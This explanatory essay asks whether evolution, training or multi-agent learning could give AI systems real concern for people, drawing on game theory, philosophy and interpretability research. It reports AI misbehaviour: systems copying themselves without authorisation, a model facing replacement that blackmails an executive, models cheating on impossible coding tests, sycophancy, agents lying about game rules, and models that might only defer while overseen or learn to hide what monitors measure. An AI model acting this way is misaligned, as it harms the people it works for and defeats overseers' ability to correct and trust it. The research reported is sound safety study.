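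Researchers disagree about how close AI systems are to evolving uncontrollably. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, or exploited weaknesses in other machines to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but warn that such abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Imperfect attempts to remove these systems would leave the most resistant ones to multiply, as antibiotics can do with bacteria.

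Boudry thinks feral AI systems will probably emerge at some point, but he expects a continuing contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of the world. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. A commenter on his essay noted that feral dogs still wag their tails at people because they descend from animals that humans bred. Feral AI systems might similarly keep some of their docility, but only until variants without it spread faster.

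Müller and his co-authors distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where they do not. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say it will be hard to use in governance until regulators can measure when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

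## Can training select for social emotions that are hard to fake?

Partner choice favours honest people only if others can recognise them before a deal begins. The economist Robert Frank proposed in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason* that some human emotions evolved because they help others recognise honest people. On his account, guilt, anger and affection make people keep promises and carry out threats even when doing so does not benefit them, and people who visibly have these emotions do better because others trust them.

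### The commitment problem

Suppose two people can start a joint venture. If both are honest, each gets 4. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 6 and the other gets 0. Anyone who stays out gets 2. The two will never meet again and nobody else will hear what happened, so neither reciprocity nor reputation gives them a reason to be honest.

A purely self-interested person would promise to be honest and then cheat, because cheating brings 6 and honesty brings only 4. A partner who expects this stays out, so both get 2 when they could have had 4. Promising more earnestly does not help, because a cheat would say the same words. This is the commitment problem, in which both people would gain from binding their own later conduct but have no way to do it. A commitment device solves the problem by making a promise or threat credible. A contract with a penalty of 3 would work here, since cheating would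 then bring only 3, but many deals have no contract and no court to enforce one.

Guilt can take the place of the penalty. If cheating would make a person feel bad enough to outweigh the extra 2 points, that person prefers to be honest even when nobody would find out. Anger makes threats credible because, as Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, it prompts people to punish a cheat however much they lose by doing so. Suppose a victim can give up 1 point to take 3 from the cheat. A victim who only counted points would not do this, because it would leave them with −1 instead of 0, but an angry victim would. The cheat would then end up with 3 points, less than the 4 from honesty, so anyone who expects this response does better by being honest. Affection can similarly hold a friendship or marriage together when one partner could do better elsewhere.

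Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, an essay on Frank's theory, explains how acting against immediate self-interest can increase a person's ultimate reward. A person who feels guilt loses 2 points each time they pass up a chance to cheat, but gets to join ventures that would otherwise exclude them. Natural selection acts on the total payoff, even though guilt affects each decision separately.

Frank's theory therefore goes further than accounts based on reciprocity and reputation, which can explain cooperation as a means to later benefits. It describes how selection could produce a disposition to cooperate even when cheating is safe and profitable.

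Some critics reject the game theory behind Frank's theory. *Emotions as strategic signals*, a review article, interprets him as relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of "constrained maximization". A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who are likely to cooperate, even though cheating them would bring a larger gain. The article considers Gauthier's idea discredited and examines how much of Frank's theory still holds without it. The simple example above avoids part of this difficulty, because someone who would rather lose 2 points than feel guilty is following their own preferences by being honest. But this doesn't explain why such a preference would spread, which depends on whether other people can see it.

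### Why the signal must be hard to copy

Guilt that nobody can detect only harms the person who feels it. They give up the gains from cheating and receive no more offers than anyone else. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives the example of a blush. Blushing may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage in situations that require trust.

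Let p be the probability that a potential partner is honest. An honest person expects a payoff of 4p from entering the venture and 2 from staying out, so entering is worthwhile only if p is above 1/2. If half the population is honest and nobody can tell who, p is 1/2 and the honest person gains nothing by entering.

Now suppose that 90 percent of honest people show some signal, such as a blush when they try to lie, and that a share m of cheats manage to mimic it. Among people who show the signal,

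p = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × m) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + m)

| Share of cheats who mimic the signal | Chance that a person showing it is honest | Expected return from entering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 2.0 |

When cheats show the signal as often as honest people do, it carries no information and no longer helps honest people. Cheats have a strong reason to mimic it, since a cheat who gets an honest partner to enter earns 6 instead of 2. The signal therefore stays useful only if it is hard to mimic. A blush is a good candidate because people cannot blush at will, whereas anyone can say "trust me".

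A signal that is hard to fake may not stay that way. Any mutation that made it easier for cheats to produce would spread, and selection would then favour people who looked more closely. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes this as an arms race that may end in a standoff or in an advantage for one side. It cites Frank's argument that people put more effort into scrutiny when cheats do more harm. In the joint venture, a reliable check saves an honest person 2 points whenever the partner would have cheated. If each check lowers that person's score by 0.2 points, checking is worthwhile only when more than one partner in ten is a cheat. Below that level people stop checking and cheats can multiply again. The likely result is a mostly honest population with some cheats.

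### Can people spot a cheat?

Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested his idea in 1993. They put 99 participants into groups of three, let each group talk for 30 minutes, and then had the members play one-round prisoner's dilemmas with one another for a few dollars. Everyone knew during the conversation that the games would follow, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem trustworthy. The participants predicted one another's choices more accurately than chance.

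Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and pooled them with the original and two earlier replications. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that people predicted cooperation from partners who cooperated, divided by the same odds for partners who defected. A ratio of 1 means people could not tell cooperators from defectors. The pooled ratio was 2.19 (95 percent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

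This ability would slightly raise an honest person's expected payoff in the joint venture. If people judge 70 percent of cheats to be honest, an odds ratio of 2.19 means they would judge about 84 percent of honest people to be honest. If half the population is honest, someone who passes this test is honest with a probability of 0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.70), or about 0.54. An honest person who enters would then expect about 2.2 points instead of 2. Selection could act on this difference, but most cheats would still pass.

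The results also varied widely. In the first of their new studies, Sparks and colleagues found no sign of accurate prediction in 60 participants (an odds ratio of 0.90). The odds ratio was 2.19 in the second study, with 84 participants, and 4.00 in the third, with 158. But players in the third study learned what their partners had chosen, so they had more reason to worry about their reputation. Without that study, the pooled ratio falls to 1.99. Sparks and colleagues also point out that students who have just met face to face may expect to meet again, even if the experimenter promises anonymity. Predictions tend to be less accurate when the game comes as a surprise or when judges only see pictures or video.

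These experiments test whether people can predict cooperation, not whether they do it by detecting guilt or sympathy. Facial expressions are an obvious candidate for how people might detect such emotions, and one of the pooled replications, by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012), studied them as honest signals of cooperative intent. But some expressions are easier to fake than they seemed. Psychologists long regarded a smile that tightens the muscles around the eyes as a sign of real enjoyment because they thought few people could produce one on purpose, but later experiments found that many people can.

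The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Frank's theory. People seem to leak some information about their intentions, even when they have a reason to hide them. But nobody has shown that the leak was large enough, over enough generations, to explain human guilt or affection.

### What training on outputs rewards

The hopeful view that Soares was answering relied on this ability to detect people who do not really care. If training could recreate that ability, AI systems might face the same pressure to really care about others. But two parts of Frank's account are missing from training.

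One factor is how hard an emotion is to mimic. A language model expresses emotion in text, and training directly adjusts the probability of that text. Writing "I'm sorry, that was my mistake" takes a model about the same amount of computation whether or not anything else in the model makes it less likely to repeat the mistake.

Two models could reply to a distressed user in the same sympathetic words for different reasons. In one, the words come from a mechanism that also leads the model to protect the user's interests when no rater is looking. The other has only learned that raters like sympathetic words. Both replies get the same score, so training strengthens whichever mechanism produced them. In the terms of the joint venture, human-feedback training rewards the mimics as much as the honest, so m can rise until the signal carries no information. Flattery that wins approval is a familiar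 result of the same process.

Training does not necessarily select against the caring mechanism. If pretraining on human text has already given a model something like it, rewarding kind replies may strengthen it. But the reward does not favor the caring mechanism over the other mechanism, so the outcome depends on which of them the model already has or can learn more easily.

The other missing part is the benefit of being trusted. In Frank's account, honest people gain because others let them join ventures they would otherwise miss. In outcome-based training, a model receives its next problem whether or not anybody trusts it. A model trained only on mathematics problems gets no reward for expressing guilt or for having a motive that guilt would reveal. Training therefore puts less pressure on its emotional language than on that of a model trained to please raters, so its emotional language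 might be better evidence of what it learned in pretraining.

### Looking behind the expression

People had to infer one another's motives from faces and voices, but developers can examine every number inside a model while it runs. This might let them check whether an expression of concern has the right cause, which our ancestors judged from hard-to-fake signals.

The most detailed attempt so far is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions,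 and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This gave them a direction in the space of activations for each emotion, which they called an emotion vector.

These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reports that a painkiller has worked and asks for more. When only the stated dose changes, from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector becomes more active.

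The vectors also affect what the model does. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

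Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. As they moved from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. In one example, the steered model cheated even though its written reasoning contained no visible sign of desperation. This is the best evidence for the counter-case, because a person reading the text would have missed what measuring the activations could show.

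Some of the effects resemble Frank's commitment devices. Subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations, as if nervousness had been restraining it. When the "angry" vector was added at high strength, the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. In Frank's theory, anger makes a threat credible because an angry person will punish regardless of the consequences. But the executive could not see the model's anger in advance, so it could not have deterred him.

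Work on other models has found similar results, at least for the tone of text. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a model along a line between joy and anger changed the emotional tone of its output, and three raters who did not know which way it had been steered all agreed on the direction. Steering towards anger also made the text incoherent. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) found features for particular emotions in seven models, and steering these features improved the models' recognition of disgust and surprise. Neither result concerns how a model treats people.

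Operators can also easily change a model's emotional expression through steering. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) presents a method that sets the type and intensity of emotion in a model's output without retraining it or changing its prompt. A company could use this to make an assistant sound warmer, and users could not tell from the text.

### What would count as finding concern?

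A vector named after an emotion may not be the motive its name suggests. In one test, the "loving" vector became more active just before the assistant's reply in every conversation, including one where the user had complained that its last answer was useless. But adding this vector made the model more sycophantic. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and recommended a test. With more of the "loving" vector, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and encouraged the belief. A developer who selected models for high activity on this vector would get warmer models, but their sycophancy would do users some harm.

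The vectors also activate for the emotions of the user and of fictional characters, so they are not specific to the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the current speaker and the other person in a conversation, but these worked the same way whoever the speakers were. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that a model can represent fear while attributing it to someone else, and that a model trained to predict human text may learn how emotions relate to one another without having any of its own. It proposes a stricter standard, which requires the internal structure to track the system's own history and circumstances in a way that the emotion concepts in its training text could not fully explain.

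Another problem is that human guilt can last for days, and Frank's theory requires it to be a stable trait that others can learn about, whereas the emotion vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or did not mention what they felt. On new dialogues of the same kind, the classifier identified hidden emotions 76 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing among the 15 emotions. On ordinary documents, however, the passages to which it responded most strongly contained little recognisable emotion, which suggests that it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. The model might store a lasting state in a form that this method cannot find, or it might have none and reconstruct the emotion from earlier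 text when needed.

Training changes these representations as well as the words. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model before and after post-training and found that vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" had become more active just before its replies, while "playful" and "spiteful" had become less active. When a lonely user said that they had stopped talking to most people because only the model understood them, the earlier version said it was honoured by their trust before raising concerns, while the later version expressed concern at once. The change in activity might reflect a change in something like the model's attitude, or only preparation for a different expression, since activity at that point in the text also predicts the emotional tone of the coming reply.

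To detect whether a model cares about others for their own sake, researchers would need to find an internal mechanism that leads it to protect someone even when doing so lowers its reward and nobody is watching. They would then need to show that the model stops protecting the person when they suppress that mechanism. The blackmail experiments partly resemble this test, since changing a vector changed how the model treated another person. But adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector also reduced blackmail, so a drop in harmful behaviour does not by itself show that the model cared about the victim.

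Stanford's Luo Lab, commenting on the Anthropic study, notes that researchers can inspect every component of a language model but do not yet know the principles by which the components work together. If they learned enough to build a reliable test of a model's internals, it could serve the same purpose as the blush in the joint venture example. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models had real concern for users, and 90 percent of both kinds sounded caring. A model chosen because it sounded caring would still have only a 50 percent chance of being caring. If 90 percent of the caring models but only 30 percent of the others passed the internal test, choosing a model that passed would raise that chance to 75 percent.

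Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, suggests a less ambitious use, in which developers monitor vectors such as "desperate" for early warning of bad behaviour. But optimising a model against any such detector can teach it to conceal what the detector measures. Sofroniew and colleagues see a similar danger in training models to suppress emotional expression.

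## Does cooperation depend on roughly equal power?

Retaliation, gossip and the choice of partners protect people only from those who would lose something by mistreating them. A farmer who cheats a neighbour may lose that neighbour's help at the next harvest, but a king who takes a peasant's grain may lose nothing. If these pressures shaped human concern among individuals of similar strength, they may not protect people from AI systems that become much more powerful than any person.

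### Hume, Hobbes, Hart and Rawls

In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind to ever retaliate against them. He thought that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing against our will. By justice he meant mainly the rules of property and promises, which people keep because everyone gains when others keep them too. People would gain nothing by keeping these rules with creatures who could not harm them, so only compassion would restrain the strong.

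*Hume on Resentment*, an article by the philosopher Annette Baier, points out that these creatures can obey, give up possessions and resent their position. They still have no part in the conventions that create rights and duties.

Hume believed that people really do stand in this relation to animals. He also wrote that Europeans had imagined themselves to be equally superior to Native Americans, and had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". In that case the stronger side was neither just nor gentle. He thought men had enough combined force to keep women in subjection, but that women could usually win a share of men's rights through charm and social skill. The weaker side may therefore have some leverage even if it would lose every fight.

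A century earlier, Thomas Hobbes argued in *The Leviathan* that no such gap separates one person from another, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought this equality leads to conflict. People with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want, so they fight over it, and some attack first because they fear attack. In his view, peace requires a sovereign with the power to punish anyone who breaks an agreement, because equality leaves nobody strong enough to be safe without one.

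In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called roughly equal power "approximate equality". He argued that people differ in strength and even more in intellect, but nobody can dominate the others for long without help. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept "mutual forbearance and compromise", which Hart considered the base of both legal and moral obligation. He also listed other conditions, including scarce resources, limited altruism and how easily people can injure one another, and stressed that such facts could change. He distinguished reasons for keeping rules from the psychological causes that make people able to keep them. His argument gives equals a reason for restraint, but it does not explain how they came to care about one another.

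John Rawls adopted Hume's conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called them the "circumstances of justice". According to Rawls, questions of justice arise when people with conflicting aims live close together, resources are moderately scarce, and people's powers are similar enough that none can dominate the rest. In *The Circumstances of Justice* (2014), Ashley Taylor describes these circumstances as the ones that make human cooperation necessary and possible, but rejects the standard accounts in Hobbes, Hume and Rawls. A common objection to those accounts is that they seem to leave out people who cannot retaliate or contribute, such as those with severe disabilities.

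That objection is about what we owe the weak, while the argument about AI depends more on how concern for others arises. Someone can believe we owe justice to the powerless and still accept that the practice of justice began among equals.

### How weaker people restrained stronger ones

Chimpanzee groups usually have a dominant male who can take food and mates by threat, but many hunter-gatherer bands have no such figure. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm attributed the difference to a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which ordinary members of the group combine to control anyone who tries to control them. In accounts of dozens of small societies, he found that people responded to would-be bullies with ridicule, disobedience, expulsion and occasionally execution.

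Weapons made this easier, since a spear or a poisoned arrow can kill a stronger man from a distance or in his sleep. The biologist Paul Bingham argued that throwing weapons also greatly reduced the danger to each member of a coalition. Only a few people at a time can grapple with a strong man, but ten can throw stones at him at once. If all ten take part and everyone throws equally well, the fight lasts about a tenth as long as a duel and each attacker receives about a tenth of the target's throws, so each runs roughly one hundredth of the risk.

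If groups killed or expelled bullies over many generations, selection would have favoured people who could control their aggression and feel bound by the group's rules. Boehm thought the human conscience evolved this way. Studies of recent hunter-gatherers show that people form coalitions against bullies, but they cannot show how often early humans did so or how strongly these coalitions affected reproduction. The later history of kings and slave owners suggests that coalitions had restrained many people's desire to dominate without removing it.

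### When retaliation hurts less

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how unequal power weakens reciprocity. Against a grim-trigger partner, cooperation requires the probability w of another round to be at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 with the usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1.

Now suppose one player is stronger, and let P be what this player earns per round after the weaker one stops cooperating. The stronger player may do nearly as well alone, or may take what the weaker one used to give. As the weaker player's retaliation hurts less, P rises towards R.

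| Stronger player's P | Loss in each round after cooperation ends | Lowest w that sustains cooperation | Average number of rounds at that w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | none below 1 | – |

The stronger player gains 2 points once by defecting. When P is 2.8, it then loses only 0.2 points per round, so it takes ten further rounds to cancel the gain. When P is 3, it loses nothing in later rounds and stays 2 points ahead however long the game lasts. The condition does not include the weaker player's payoffs. Even if that player depends completely on cooperation, its dependence gives a purely self-interested partner no reason to continue cooperating.

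If the relationship is long enough, a little concern for the weaker player for its own sake can sustain cooperation when the threat of retaliation no longer deters the stronger one. Suppose the stronger player values each point the weaker player gets at a tenth of a point of its own. The weaker player gets 3 in each round of cooperation, 0 when betrayed and 1 in each round after that. With w = 0.9 and P = 3, cooperating is worth 33 to the stronger player and defecting is worth 32.9.

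### Inequality in repeated games

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), studied a related game in which players differ in both resources and productivity. In each round, player i receives an endowment eᵢ and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The game multiplies each contribution by that player's productivity rᵢ and divides the pool equally among all n players. Everyone can sustain full contributions if and only if, for each player with an endowment,

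(w/n) × (sum of rⱼeⱼ over the other players) ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n) × eᵢ

The left side is what the player would lose in the next round if the others stopped contributing, and the right side is what the player saves by contributing nothing now.

If two players both have a productivity of 1.6, each unit contributed returns 0.8 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, so the giver loses 0.2. With equal endowments, cooperation requires w to be at least 0.25. If one player has three quarters of the total endowment, w must be at least 0.75. Once the richer player has 80 percent, no w below 1 is enough, because the poorer player has too little to withhold.

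Some inequality in endowments can help cooperation when the players' productivities differ. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 and equal endowments, cooperation requires w to be at least 0.37. The less productive player is more tempted to hold back, because they get back less of each contribution they make. Giving the more productive player about 69 percent of the resources reduces this temptation and lowers the required w to 0.17.

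Hauser and colleagues then tested pairs of people in an online experiment. Total earnings were highest when the more productive player also had the larger endowment. Most of these richer players contributed the same fraction of their endowment as their partner, even when this meant giving three times as much. When the less productive player had the larger endowment, cooperation quickly broke down. The richer player often matched only the absolute amount the partner gave.

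This result gives only limited reassurance about relations with AI systems, which might be both more productive than people and better supplied with resources. The game multiplies only what players put into the pool, so a productive player cannot use its advantage alone. Suppose the player with productivity 1.9 could also turn each unit it kept into 1.9. Contributing a unit would then leave it 0.95 worse off, while each unit contributed by an equally endowed partner would bring it only 0.65, so no value of w would sustain cooperation. The rules also prevent players from taking one another's endowments.

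### Would powerful AI systems still trade with people?

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will have a reason to reciprocate with people only while people can benefit them. A system about as capable as a person might gain from exchanging favours with people, but a far more capable one would gain very little. He compares people's position to that of ravens, with whom we rarely cooperate because we have no strong reciprocal relationship with them. He expects AI systems to find one another useful and to leave people out. In the table above, this is the case where P has risen almost to R.

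According to the economic theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 programs or make 100 machine parts, while a person can write 1 program or make 10 parts. The AI system gives up one program for each part it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a program. If the person trades 5 parts for 1 of the AI system's programs, both gain. The person can make 10 parts in an hour and trade half of them, ending up with 5 parts and a program, which would take an hour and a half to make alone. The AI system spends a hundredth of an hour writing the program and gets parts that would have taken it five hundredths of an hour to make.

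Yudkowsky and Soares claim on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. That alone does not refute the reply, because the example already assumes that the person is worse at both tasks. But the AI system saves only 2.4 minutes for each hour that the person works, so it loses by trading if arranging the exchange and checking the parts takes longer than that.

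The system may also have a better use for the resources that keep the person alive. Suppose the person's energy and materials could run the AI system for three more minutes, enough to make 5 parts. Trade gains it the equivalent of only 4, so it would gain more by taking the resources. The efficiency claim matters in this case. Working horses could still pull loads after engines arrived, but owners bred fewer of them once engines did the work for less than the cost of a horse's upkeep.

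The theory of comparative advantage shows that voluntary trade can be better than no trade. It assumes that each side controls its own resources and can refuse an offer, but Hume's weak creatures cannot refuse and "must instantly resign" whatever the strong covet. Gains from trade may give a powerful party a reason to leave the weak their property, but they do not protect that property if taking it is more profitable.

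Law might protect people's property even if AI systems become much more powerful than people. If many AI systems had roughly equal power, they would need property rules among themselves, and they might respect people's property so as not to weaken those rules. This is more plausible while people and AI systems own things together and depend on the same courts. But Hume's example of the Europeans is a reason not to rely on it. Europeans kept strict property rules among themselves while dispossessing Native Americans, and this didn't weaken the rules because everyone could see whom the exception covered. AI systems could tell people from other AI systems at least as easily.

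People could also form coalitions, as Boehm's hunter-gatherers did, and Hendrycks considers this more promising than reciprocity. Hobbes observed that no fixed number of allies gives security, because the number needed depends on "comparison with the enemy we fear". Against much more capable AI systems, people would probably need other AI systems as allies, and those systems would need a reason to include people in the coalition.

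### When the strong care for the weak

An infant cannot retaliate, spread gossip or find other parents, yet most parents give up a great deal to care for their infants. Hamilton's rule explains how such care could evolve without equal power. In his earlier *Treatise*, Hume observed that we blame a father who neglects his child because his neglect shows a lack of "natural affection". Parents also face pressure from relatives, neighbours and courts, so other adults' power gives a child some protection.

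Weakness alone does not make the strong care for the weak. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. People nurse sick dogs while raising and killing pigs in enormous numbers. In each case, how the stronger party treats the weaker depends on whether it has a drive to care and on what triggers that drive.

A powerless recipient also has trouble correcting the wrong kind of care. An adult who dislikes a friend's help can argue, refuse it or end the friendship, and over time people learn from such objections what others want. A dog has no similar way to correct an owner who overfeeds it. An AI system could sincerely aim to look after people and still give them a life they would reject, if they had no way to make it respond to their objections.

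### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI systems. He argued that superintelligent systems would try to survive and gain more control, so people could not expect to keep control over them (Fortune, 2025). He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He also said that AI would replace people if it did not parent them (American University, *Hinton and AI*, 2025).

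Hinton's example of a baby influencing its mother is less unusual than he suggests if we compare only their intelligence. A scientist may take orders from a less intelligent manager because the manager controls the scientist's salary. The baby is a better model for Hinton's purpose because it has neither superior intelligence nor any other power over its mother, who responds to its cry only because she already has a drive to do so.

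Kin selection took a long time to produce that drive, and Entrepreneur reported that Hinton did not know how to create it in a machine. But he argued that it would last, because most caring AI mothers would not want us to die and so would not want to remove their maternal instinct (zhangxinyue, 2025, for TMTPost). This is reasonable, since an agent that cares about someone has a reason to go on caring. But a system with a faulty version of the instinct would also have a reason to keep it.

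Parental drives in nature do go wrong in this way. A small bird will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has outgrown it, because the chick gives the right cues. A system with a drive to produce signs of human contentment might likewise prefer simulated smiles to the interests of real people.

Hinton's critics disagree with him for different reasons. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. It adds that simulated caring does not guarantee good behaviour when incentives change, and that maternal instinct is a doubtful and culturally loaded idea. Thagard's objection is strongest against the claim that a machine could feel what a mother feels. It is weaker if the aim is only for a machine to treat people's welfare as an end, which need not involve feeling. The worry about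 changing incentives applies in both cases.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, favoured hard-wired guardrails. According to illuminem, he named "submission to humans" and "empathy", together with simple rules such as not running people over. Submission would keep people in charge, while empathy might still protect them if they lost control. Hinton thought trying to force AI systems to submit was misguided, because he expected them to become too capable for forced submission to last.

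### Who holds the power during training?

During training, developers have far more power than the model. They choose its tasks, set its rewards, change its parameters and can delete it, while the model can do almost nothing to them. Its good behaviour towards people could come from concern for them or from deference to whoever can correct it. If overseers can detect and penalise bad behaviour in every episode, both dispositions earn the same reward, and they would lead to different behaviour only when people could no longer correct the model.

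Learning under someone else's power can produce more than deference. Children grow up under their parents' control, and many later care for parents who have become too frail to reward or punish them. But children begin life with social drives that make them capable of attachment, and according to the argument from missing social selection, AI systems may have no equivalent.

Developers could try to separate the two dispositions by giving the model control of, for example, a simulated company whose staff cannot override its decisions, and rewarding it for respecting the staff's interests. This would at least penalise a model that exploited every weaker party it met. However, the developers would still decide the reward, so a model that recognised the exercise as training could show restraint towards the staff out of deference to the developers.

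## Do multi-agent training environments supply social pressure?

A model that trains alone has no partners to mistreat, but developers can train several agents together, so that each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent that treats its partners badly might then earn less, because they can stop helping it, avoid it or warn others about it. This could recreate some of the pressures that acted on our ancestors. But the simplest form of multi-agent training usually makes agents less cooperative.

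### One update in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two learners play a one-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each starts by cooperating half the time. Cooperation then earns an average of (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, and defection (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The overall average is 2.25, so cooperation scores 0.75 below it and defection 0.75 above it. The update therefore makes cooperation less likely.

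Say the update lowers each learner's rate of cooperation from 50 to 40 percent. If only one learner changed, its average score would rise to 2.4, but both change, so both averages fall to 2.04. Each update treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, even though the partner is learning too.

The next update pushes in the same direction. If the partner cooperates with probability q, defection earns more than cooperation by

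[5q + (1 − q)] − 3q = 1 + q

This is never less than 1, so the learners continue until both almost always defect and earn 1 point each instead of 3.

Playing many rounds makes cooperation possible, but learners may not learn to cooperate. A partner that starts by choosing at random doesn't retaliate against defection, so it gives a learner no reason to cooperate, and both learners tend to learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. The very patient Q-learners that Geng and colleagues studied are an exception.

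Researchers have found similar behaviour in richer games. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of neural network agents to collect apples in a small world where each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but fired more often when apples were scarce.

### What happens to language models?

Those agents began with no knowledge of people, whereas language models have read a great deal about fairness and trust. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this knowledge protects them in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent only for its own score. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so the models could not simply recall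 the standard advice.

Another game, Trust-and-Split, requires communication. In each round, two agents receive private rock-paper-scissors hands. Coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The agents exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. They earn most in the long run if they report their hands honestly and always leave the coins to whoever values them more.

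Training on plain self-interested reward made every model family greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models at first earned more than they would have from mutual defection, but then drifted towards defecting on each other. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but still tried to take all the coins. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and this was enough to override whatever cooperative habits the models had.

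Piche and colleagues also trained an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit its opponent, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. These experiments measured only play within the games, so they do not show whether the models also became less considerate elsewhere. But they are evidence against the hope that a model's human-like starting point will keep it cooperative when training rewards defection.

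### Rewards that include others' outcomes

The most direct remedy is to add a fraction w of the partner's score to each agent's own, as with copies of the same model. In the one-round game above, choosing to cooperate raises the partner's score by 3 if the partner cooperates and by 4 if the partner defects, or 4 − q on average. Cooperation therefore earns the higher reward when

w(4 − q) > 1 + q

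If the partner cooperates half the time, w must exceed about 0.43. Any w above 2/3 favours cooperation whatever the partner does.

In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues instead reduced an agent's reward when it earned more or less than others in its group, a rough equivalent of guilt and envy. The penalty helped groups keep a shared river clean and avoid stripping an orchard of its apples.

In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent for the sum of both agents' scores. These agents earned 49.9 points each per round when they played each other, compared with 27.5 for greedy agents playing each other. But they had not learned to protect themselves, and against greedy agents they earned only 17.5 points while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

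Shared rewards can therefore produce reliable help, but they don't do so through social pressure. The partner's interests would count just as much if the partner could do nothing in return. Sharing rewards is closer to designing an innate drive than to recreating the conditions that might have produced one.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

An agent can also learn to cooperate for its own benefit if its update accounts for how its partner learns. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. An ordinary learner finds the best response to its partner's current behaviour, while a LOLA learner also estimates how its own behaviour will affect the partner's next update. If it cooperates only with a partner that cooperates, the partner's update will favour cooperation, which benefits the LOLA learner. In the repeated prisoner's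 dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, whereas ordinary learners learned to defect.

According to Piche and colleagues, LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. They used a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment, which replaces agent 1's usual advantage in round t with

A₁(t) + βγ × H × A₂(t)

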